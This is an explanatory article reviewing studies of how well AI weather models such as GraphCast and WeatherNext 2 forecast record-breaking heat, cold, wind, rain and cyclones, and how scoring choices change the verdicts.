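The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, produces the 40,962 nodes. GraphCast keeps the edges from every stage, so the longest span about 7,000 kilometres and the shortest about 120. The 16 layers would carry information only about 1,900 kilometres if the mesh had just its shortest edges. The long edges let information cross much of the globe in one six-hour step.

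Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to minimise its squared error, first over one step and eventually over twelve steps (three days). Training over more steps improved the later days of a forecast but made them blurrier. GraphCast beat HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for).

Many studies test GraphCast, a GNN, alongside models of other kinds. AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, is also a GNN, though it uses attention over bands of latitude. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are transformers, which are built from attention layers, and FourCastNet is a transformer that mixes information using Fourier transforms. Results for these three transformers are only indirect evidence about GNNs.

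### Local records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month at each grid point on land outside Antarctica. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With 244,450 grid points and two readings a day, about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record.

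The records came from far fewer independent events. A heatwave measuring 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres near the equator covers about 1,300 grid points and can break the record at all of them for days.

Over all land weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models, including Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days.

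The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. In forecasts two days ahead, the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record, as if the forecasts could not go far beyond the old extreme at each place. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number, or slightly too many for heat at short lead times.

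Correcting for a bias in one direction by shifting all the forecasts by the same amount would not close the gap between GraphCast and HRES. Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up or down by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, and at each setting measured the share of records it predicted and the share of its warnings that were right. HRES still predicted more records than GraphCast for the same share of correct warnings.

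The ranking was the same in 2018 and when the researchers defined records over a 31-day window around each date, which reduced the number of heat records in 2020 to 90,471. It also held for an operational version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, even though that data included the test year, which should have helped the model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models extrapolate poorly because they interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in HRES still apply to unprecedented weather. The errors are well documented, but this explanation is less certain. The records were local, so the training data probably included most of the record temperatures at other locations, like the 40 °C afternoon in Baghdad in the first section. Researchers also disagree about how to score the models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models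 for Extreme Events* (2026) ranks AI models above HRES on records, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) favours AI models that forecast a range of outcomes, as the next section explains.

### Other tests of extremes

Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared HRES with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on extreme weather. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, they found no significant drawbacks in the AI models. The definition of "extreme" may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that many evaluations set the threshold at around the top 5 per cent of values, and a model may forecast these 1-in-20 values well but 1-in-1,100 values badly.

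*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses events from 2020 to 2024, chosen for their effects on people instead of their rarity. It checks most forecasts against weather stations, storm reports and cyclone tracks. For some hazards it also includes marginal days, when the weather was less severe, because otherwise a model could score well by always forecasting a disaster. The table compares AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES.

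| Event | How the AI models compared with HRES |
|---|---|
| 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest | Only AIFS was better on the peak temperature at every lead time; none was better on the lows |
| Marginal temperature events | All were better |
| Severe storms | Better at outlining the area at risk, but they overpredicted risk on marginal days |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Usually better on the area covered, but worse on the landfall position in Europe and Australia |
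| Tropical cyclones at landfall | Mostly better on pressure in the Western Hemisphere, but worse on wind in the Eastern |

The two GNNs got different results on the Pacific Northwest heatwave, so a graph architecture does not by itself determine how well a model handles extreme heat. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues concluded that assessments of AI forecasts often depend on the type of event, and even on which event is chosen.

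### Cyclones withheld from training

To test whether a model can extrapolate, researchers need to control which events it trains on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, which takes much less compute to train than GraphCast. They trained it from scratch on five versions of ERA5, five times each, and tested the 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class.

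| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| All samples with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

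Stronger cyclones have lower central pressures. The third training set contained no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa), whereas a Category 5 cyclone in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts with each kind of model. Almost all the forecasts from the first two kinds fell below 970 hPa, but those from the third kind stayed above 980 hPa, which would have meant a moderate Category 3 storm.

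The models that had never trained on strong cyclones wrongly weakened the storm even when a forecast started from one, bringing its pressure back towards the range in their training data. The second row of the table shows that the smaller training set was not the cause. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because these models forecast global weather and the cyclones' tracks about as well as the others.

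The models' training data did include pressures below 988 hPa, but in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Low pressure therefore comes with different wind patterns in the two kinds of storm, so training on low pressures outside the tropics was not enough to prepare the models for tropical cyclones.

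Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. Models trained without any strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limits because they learn in a similar way. That is plausible for GNNs, but this experiment did not test one.

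### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The same group examined two GNNs after an extraordinary storm hit the United Arab Emirates. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model might forecast such an event. Extrapolation means learning from weaker storms in the same place, while translocation means learning from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong.

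The table gives the highest 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around Dubai.

| Source | Peak rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|
| Highest in the training data | 33 |
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 |
| GraphCast, five days ahead | Over 50 |
| AIFS, five days ahead | Over 50 |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | Over 40 |
| FuXi, five days ahead | About 25 |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 |
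| GraphCast after fine-tuning on capped rainfall | Slightly over 30 |

These averages are much lower than the rainfall at some weather stations. Dubai Airport received 144 mm in 24 hours and the wettest station 259.5 mm, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). GraphCast's forecast would have warned of an exceptional storm, but not of how much rain would fall at the airport. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the storm does not show an advantage for AI.

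The last row of the table comes from an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues found many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain as Dubai's, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. They capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 mm, left the data around Dubai unchanged and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data. The new version still forecast the winds and pressure of the Dubai storm correctly, but its rainfall forecast fell to just over 30 mm. Its accuracy on other weather barely changed.

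This is strong evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated without them. The cyclone study removed the strong storms, whereas this one kept them and gave them false rainfall values. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned that even the wettest air masses produce no more than 30 mm, which would also impair extrapolation. Removing the storms and retraining GraphCast from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive.

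Translocation is easy to understand in GraphCast because its weights are shared across locations, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the same weights that later produce a forecast for Dubai. Sun and colleagues also found that the six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai responded to conditions around the world, partly through the long edges of the mesh. They suggest this as another possible route for translocation, but the result mainly shows which inputs affect a forecast, not which past storms the model learned from.

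Translocation did not make GraphCast reliable for heavy rain in general. Five of the heaviest similar storms from 2020 to 2023 each brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's forecasts of these storms five days ahead peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

Part of the reason is that training on squared error favours lower peaks when the location of the rain is uncertain. Suppose 90 mm is equally likely to fall on either of two neighbouring grid points, leaving the other dry. Forecasting 90 mm at one of them gives a total squared error of either 0 or 16,200, or 8,100 on average. Forecasting 45 mm at both always gives 4,050, so training favours a forecast with half the true peak. FuXi's two forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation. The model's training data was the same for both, but the forecast made five days ahead, when the location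 of the rain was less certain, had a much lower peak.

The Dubai storm forecast appears to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues. The forecast was a single success with rain, which they left out of their test, while their results are averaged over many thousands of temperature and wind records. GraphCast may be able to transfer what it learns between regions and still fall short of most local records.

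### Small changes in the starting state

Nobody knows the state of the atmosphere exactly, so forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting states. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is, and should reflect how quickly small differences grow in the real atmosphere.

In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, which limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however accurate the starting state. This limit is known as the butterfly effect. If halving the starting error added one day of useful forecasts, for example, and each further halving added half as much as the one before, even a nearly perfect starting state would add less than two days. If errors instead doubled every day whatever their size, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would add about ten days.

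Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no butterfly effect in AI models trained on ERA5 or on a simulated climate. Small differences in starting conditions grew at the same rate whatever their size, whereas in two physics-based models the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The two kinds of model behaved similarly when the starting differences were large, so the fault matters most for very small errors. Like an over-robust classifier, the AI models respond too weakly to changes that should affect their output.

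The researchers trace the missing effect to training data that omits small, fast processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. A network given all the variables at short intervals amplified small differences rapidly, but its forecast errors were about seven times larger.

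Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, behaved similarly. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small differences grew quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also generated more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces the real effect.

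They did not run GraphCast, but they cite tests by Selz and Craig (2026) in which several very different AI models also lacked the effect. They ask whether the missing physics helps explain failures on unprecedented weather, but do not answer the question.

### What a retrospective forecast can show

An accurate forecast of a past disaster shows that the model could have been used to warn of it, but whether the model extrapolated depends on what its training data contained. This is becoming harder to control. McGovern and colleagues test models on weather from 2020 to 2024, but they note that some recent models are trained on all of ERA5, which includes those years.

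The starting state also matters. A forecast made one day before a heat record may start with the hot air already in place, while one made eight days before has to produce it. Success at a short lead time is therefore weaker evidence that the model can generate an unprecedented event. However, the cyclone experiment shows that a model can fail even when the starting state contains a strong storm.

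GraphCast underestimated heavy rain that was well within its training range, so underestimating a record does not prove that the forecast failed because the event was unprecedented. A fairer test would compare each record with an equally intense event that had precedents in the training data. Smoothing should affect the forecasts of both events, while a failure to extrapolate should affect only the forecast of the record.

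Individual cases are also easy to over-interpret. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark of AI weather models, treats case studies as anecdotal evidence. In one of its examples, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast a hurricane's track well but made the storm too weak, so the verdict depends on whether a researcher examines track or intensity.

Withholding events from training avoids many of these problems, but it takes a lot of computing time. Each FourCastNet model took about a week to train on four graphics processors. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, so training 25 versions one after another on the same hardware would take almost two years.

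Historical data also contains very few events that were extreme by global standards, but climate simulations can produce as many as researchers need. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of data from a simplified climate model, then compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 simulated summers. Its estimates of how often heatwaves of a given strength occur were wrong, even for those expected about once a decade. Its estimate was correct for heatwaves in France expected about once in 2,000 years, but only because its curve of frequency against strength happened to cross the true one at that point.

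## How the choice of score changes the verdict on extremes

Zhang and colleagues found that HRES beat the AI weather models on days when records were broken. Several other studies from 2026 are more favourable to AI. They test newer models, but they also score forecasts differently, which can reverse the ranking of the same forecasts.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes still possible. An ideal model forecasts 41 °C, and its errors average zero over many such days, but its forecast is always too low on the hottest of them.

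| Days checked | Share of all days (%) | Average temperature (°C) | Average error of the ideal forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 41 °C | 50 | 41.8 | −0.8 |
| Above 42 °C | 16 | 42.5 | −1.5 |
| Above 43 °C | 2 | 43.4 | −2.4 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the error grows because each successive row keeps only hotter days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any ideal forecast of the mean, raising the threshold never shrinks the average shortfall if the forecaster's information stays fixed. The larger errors that Zhang and colleagues found for bigger records could therefore appear even in a model that has no difficulty extrapolating.

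Scoring forecasts only on the hottest days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who says 43 °C every day has an RMSE of 0.65 on days above 42 °C, compared with 1.59 for the ideal forecast. Over all days, the exaggerated forecast is much worse, with an RMSE of 2.24 compared with the ideal forecast's 1.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. In its simulation, adding 2.5 standard deviations to an ideal forecast raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all cases, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes. The effect weakens when outcomes are easy to predict, because an ideal forecast is then close to the truth even for extreme outcomes.

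The problem also occurs outside weather forecasting. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shopkeeper who runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone predicted the demand. Reviewing only such days makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too low. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by their forecast, because an ideal forecast's errors average zero within each group.

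### Scores that keep the non-events

A proper score has the best expected value when the forecaster reports the true distribution, so exaggeration cannot improve it on average. The simplest one for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. In the example, the chance of exceeding 42 °C is 16 per cent. Forecasting that chance gives an average score of 0.13, while forecasting 100 per cent gives 0.84. On the days that do exceed 42 °C, though, the honest forecast scores 0.71 and the certain one scores a perfect 0.

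The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but includes only thresholds above a chosen level, such as the old record. It ignores how a forecast divides probability below that level, but still penalises any probability above it on days when nothing extreme happens.

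The next table compares an honest forecast, centred on 41 °C, with an exaggerated one, centred on 43 °C. Both have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the score counts only thresholds above 42 °C.

| Cases | Honest forecast | Exaggerated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A day that reaches 43 °C | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Any day that stays at or below 42 °C | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| Average over all days | 0.08 | 0.56 |

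If the ordinary days were removed, the exaggerated forecast would score better. Multiplying each day's score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same problem. Lerch and colleagues show that a forecaster's best strategy is then to multiply the true distribution by the weight, which overstates the chance of the most heavily weighted outcomes.

### The same forecasts under three scores

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several scores to the same forecasts for 2022. It compared HRES with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora (another AI model) that start from ECMWF's operational data. Its co-authors include the first author of the original record study.

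HRES generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind when only the records that occurred were scored, in line with the original study. HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times under a threshold-weighted squared error that includes every day. Neither kind of model was consistently ahead under the recalibrated score described below.

The table shows how often each model forecast a record, over all lead times from one to ten days.

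| Model | Heat records missed (%) | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms (%) | Heat records forecast per actual record | Wind records missed (%) | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms (%) | Wind records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 65 | 1.52 | 62 | 62 | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 0.60 | 91 | 68 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 0.38 | 90 | 36 | 0.15 |
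| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 0.37 | 96 | 76 | 0.18 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised many false alarms for heat. Scoring only actual records leaves out those false alarms. The threshold-weighted squared error, by contrast, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. With a threshold of 42 °C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 41 °C on a day that reaches 43 °C, and 3 for forecasting 43 °C on a day that reaches only 41 °C. This score also favours models trained on squared error, because the conditional mean is still the best forecast under this score.

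Which of the two scores is better depends on how harmful a missed record is compared with a false alarm. On F1, which balances these two errors, HRES ranks first for heat, cold and wind in Biegert and colleagues' results. For wind, it scores 0.38, compared with 0.17 for Aurora, the best of the AI models. However, the researchers acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours HRES, because the data they treated as the truth came from the same forecasting system.

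### Comparing information instead of raw forecasts

A forecast that is always too low can still be informative. For example, a model might predict 38 °C whenever the temperature reaches 42 °C, and 36 °C whenever it reaches 39 °C. It would miss every temperature above 40 °C, but anyone who knew this pattern could work out the actual temperature exactly from the forecast.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* measures this kind of information by recalibrating every model in the same way:

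1. Collect a model's 702 forecasts for 2020 at one place and lead time, with the outcomes.
2. Replace each forecast with a probability distribution built from those outcomes. A higher forecast must never give a lower distribution.
3. Of all the ways to do this, choose the one with the lowest average CRPS.
4. Score the resulting distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the old record as the threshold.

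GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records at every lead time, for temperature, air pressure, wind and rain. An AI model's raw forecasts can therefore be too mild but still contain more information about which days will be extreme. In the 2022 comparison by Biegert and colleagues, which used a different dataset as the truth, HRES did best on this score at short lead times.

The recalibration uses the outcomes it is then tested on. Only a third of grid points had any heat records in 2020, with an average of about three record readings each, so the method fits a handful of known events. It also could not have produced real warnings, because its distributions contain only temperatures from the data used to fit them. If that data is part of the archive that defines the records, the method gives any new record zero probability, and all the models would get the same score.

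### AI ensembles beyond the old record

An ensemble gives a range of outcomes, so it can assign some probability to a record even when its average forecast falls short of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini come from Google DeepMind, and GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, the probabilistic counterpart of GraphCast. The other two, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, are based on a transformer and a convolutional network respectively, so their results are less relevant to GNNs.

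The researchers took the highest and lowest values for each month and place from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. In forecasts 48 hours ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble's for heat records and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold records. At ten days, the gains had shrunk to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. For wind at 48 hours, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse.

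They also raised the threshold above the old record, in steps based on how much each month's extreme normally varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the 48-hour gain for heat rose to between 55 and 62 per cent. But only 28 of the 5,129 heat-record readings were that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

The growing gain does not mean that the AI ensembles got better at predicting the most extreme heat. At the deepest threshold, the physics ensemble forecast 8.31 times as many heat events as occurred, which worsened its score. Non-events also account for about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain at the ordinary record threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, on days when a heat record fell, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's, and 18 per cent worse at the deepest threshold.

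Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, because people stop heeding warnings that keep proving wrong, but it differs from recognising a record heatwave in advance. For cold, WeatherNext 2 did forecast the events themselves better than the physics ensemble. At the most extreme threshold, its average threshold-weighted CRPS on those events was 0.379, about half the ensemble's 0.737.

### Records above every member of the ensemble

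Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat over land in the same year, with forecasts up to five days ahead. They compared the physics ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 members of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the 64 members of WeatherNext 2.

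This comparison uses only days when a record fell, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too, and a high miss rate does not prove that an ensemble is bad. In the earlier example, all 50 members of an ideal ensemble would forecast too low a temperature on only about 2 per cent of all days, but on about 60 per cent of days above 43 °C.

A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of records, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but this was partly because it forecast too many records.

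The proper scores are better evidence. At three days ahead, Brier scores for heat records improved on the uncorrected physics ensemble's by 24 per cent with WeatherNext 2, 21 per cent with WeatherGen and 14 per cent with simple statistical correction of the physics ensemble. Correction alone therefore achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain.

Wessel and colleagues also checked tail calibration, which asks whether a user can trust the probabilities a forecast gives to extremes. It has two conditions:

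- Extremes happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. If 1,000 forecasts each give a 3 per cent chance of a record, about 30 records should follow.
- When an extreme happens, its size fits the forecast. For example, half of the extremes should exceed the size that the forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of exceeding, if an extreme occurs.

Both AI ensembles came close to meeting the two conditions. WeatherNext 2's ratio of observed to forecast records was 0.97, compared with 1.48 for the physics ensemble and 0.72 for the corrected version. A ratio near 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because too many forecast records in one region can cancel out too few in another.

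### Does the physics ensemble forecast too many records or too few?

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics ensemble greatly over-forecast heat extremes, while Wessel and colleagues found that it under-forecast them. The papers define their ratios in opposite ways, so a value above 1 means over-forecasting in one and under-forecasting in the other. The findings still disagree after the ratios are converted to the same scale, but the studies did not measure the same events.

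| | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio as published | Forecast to observed, 8.31 | Observed to forecast, 1.48 |
| Events forecast per event observed | 8.31 | 0.68 |
| Threshold | Two standard deviations beyond the record | The record itself |
| Period that defines the records | 1979–2021 | 1979–2017 |
| Hours of the day | One record for both daily readings | A separate record for each hour |
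| Data taken as the truth | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
| Grid spacing | 1.5° | 0.25° |
| Lead time | Two days | Three days |

HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, and ECMWF produces this state by combining its model with the latest observations. The difference between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 probably does not explain the large surplus in the first column. In the dataset used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES-fc0 contains only 21 events at the deepest heat threshold, compared with 28 in ERA5, so using HRES-fc0 would make the surplus larger.

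The threshold and the time of day are more likely explanations. An ensemble can give too little probability to ordinary records and too much to very extreme ones, especially if the model's own climate runs warmer than ERA5 in a few places. With only 28 events, a few such places could have a large effect on the ratio. Using a single record for both daily readings also mostly tests daytime heat, because a night-time reading rarely beats a record set during the day. The three-day forecasts in the other study were for midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, and Wessel and colleagues found the physics ensemble much better calibrated by day.

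### How the verification reference reverses the ranking

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both estimate the state of the atmosphere, but they often differ on where a record was set. In the 2022 data used by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 had 622,799 heat-record readings and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. ERA5 has a coarser grid, about 31 kilometres compared with 9 for HRES-fc0, so it smooths out mountains and coastlines.

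Van Velthoven and colleagues reused single-value forecasts for 2020 to test how much the choice of verification reference matters. They kept the forecasts and the list of records from ERA5 fixed, and changed only the dataset used to calculate the errors. The table gives the RMSE for forecasts 48 hours ahead.

| Model | Heat records, ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind records, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
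|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranked last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against HRES-fc0. The AI models were trained on ERA5, while HRES starts from HRES-fc0 and belongs to the same forecasting system. The ranking also reverses for ordinary temperatures, so the effect isn't specific to extremes. For wind records, HRES had the lowest error against either reference.

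In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference dataset, which avoids penalising a model for differences between the datasets. On heat records in the 2020 forecasts, HRES would still beat GraphCast under this method, with an RMSE of 1.16 against 1.42. But the models would then be scored on different sets of records, so this comparison is not quite fair either.

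The newer AI ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, both fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, lost most of their advantage on record-breaking events when Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5. At three days ahead, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did best against ERA5 and worst against HRES-fc0.

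Weather station observations are a more independent check, although both datasets use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours. This is probably the strongest evidence for the AI ensembles on heat. But half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with just over 60 per cent for the physics ensemble.

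### Tropical cyclones in 2025

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles, including FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), on tropical cyclones. They scored track forecasts by turning the ensemble members' predicted positions into a smooth probability map and measuring how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. An ensemble split between two possible paths can score well if the storm takes either one, even though the ensemble's average position might lie between them.

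The AI model FGN gave better track scores than the physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. The researchers started with 53 storms but left out those that too few members of each ensemble forecast. However, Chalumeau and colleagues note that GEFS, an American physics-based ensemble, beat the AI ensembles on tracks in TCBench, another 2026 benchmark.

FGN's peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, and its ensemble still had calibration errors. Every storm in the test had reached at least 64 knots, so the forecaster's dilemma would make even an ideal ensemble's average look weak. But the physics ensemble was tested on the same storms, and its average peak wind stayed within 10 per cent of the reference, so the choice of storms is unlikely to explain the gap. The test also included no periods without cyclones, so it does not measure how often each model forecasts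 storms that never form.

### What remains of the original criticism

The forecaster's dilemma explains why a good forecast of the mean looks too low on record days, but it does not fully explain why HRES did better. Suppose a physics model has the same information but forecasts a random draw from the distribution centred on 41 °C instead of the mean. On days above 42 °C, the draw is also too low by 1.5 °C on average, because it is independent of the random variation that made those days hot. Its RMSE is 1.88 °C, compared with 1.59 °C for the mean forecast. Selecting record days therefore does not favour an unbiased physics model when forecasts are scored by RMSE.

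Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the physics ensemble's average for more than 80 per cent of heat records, whereas a random draw would do so only about half the time. They attribute the lower error of HRES to its being a single run, which does not shrink towards the mean, but that alone would not produce such a high share. HRES must have had some other advantage on records. It may run too hot, share errors with the data used to check it, or contain information that the AI models lack. Its surplus of heat-record forecasts in 2022 is consistent with running too hot.

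Shrinking towards the mean explains why AI models that forecast a single value predict too few records. In the example, the ideal mean forecast never exceeds 42 °C, while a random draw exceeds it 16 per cent of the time.

The criticism is strongest for wind. HRES had the lowest error on actual wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, while the AI ensembles' results were mixed. But in cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the lower error against ERA5, at 0.90 metres per second compared with 1.11 for HRES. Against HRES-fc0, the two were nearly equal. This suggests that HRES's lead came mainly from records that GraphCast failed to forecast.

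For heat, the ensemble results contradict the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, but they do not show that the models can forecast temperatures higher than any in their training data. Most of the ensemble evidence comes from a single year, 2022.

The original warning still applies to anyone who accepts a single AI forecast without question. In 2022, GraphCast forecast only 60 per cent as many heat records as occurred, and only 27 per cent as many wind records.
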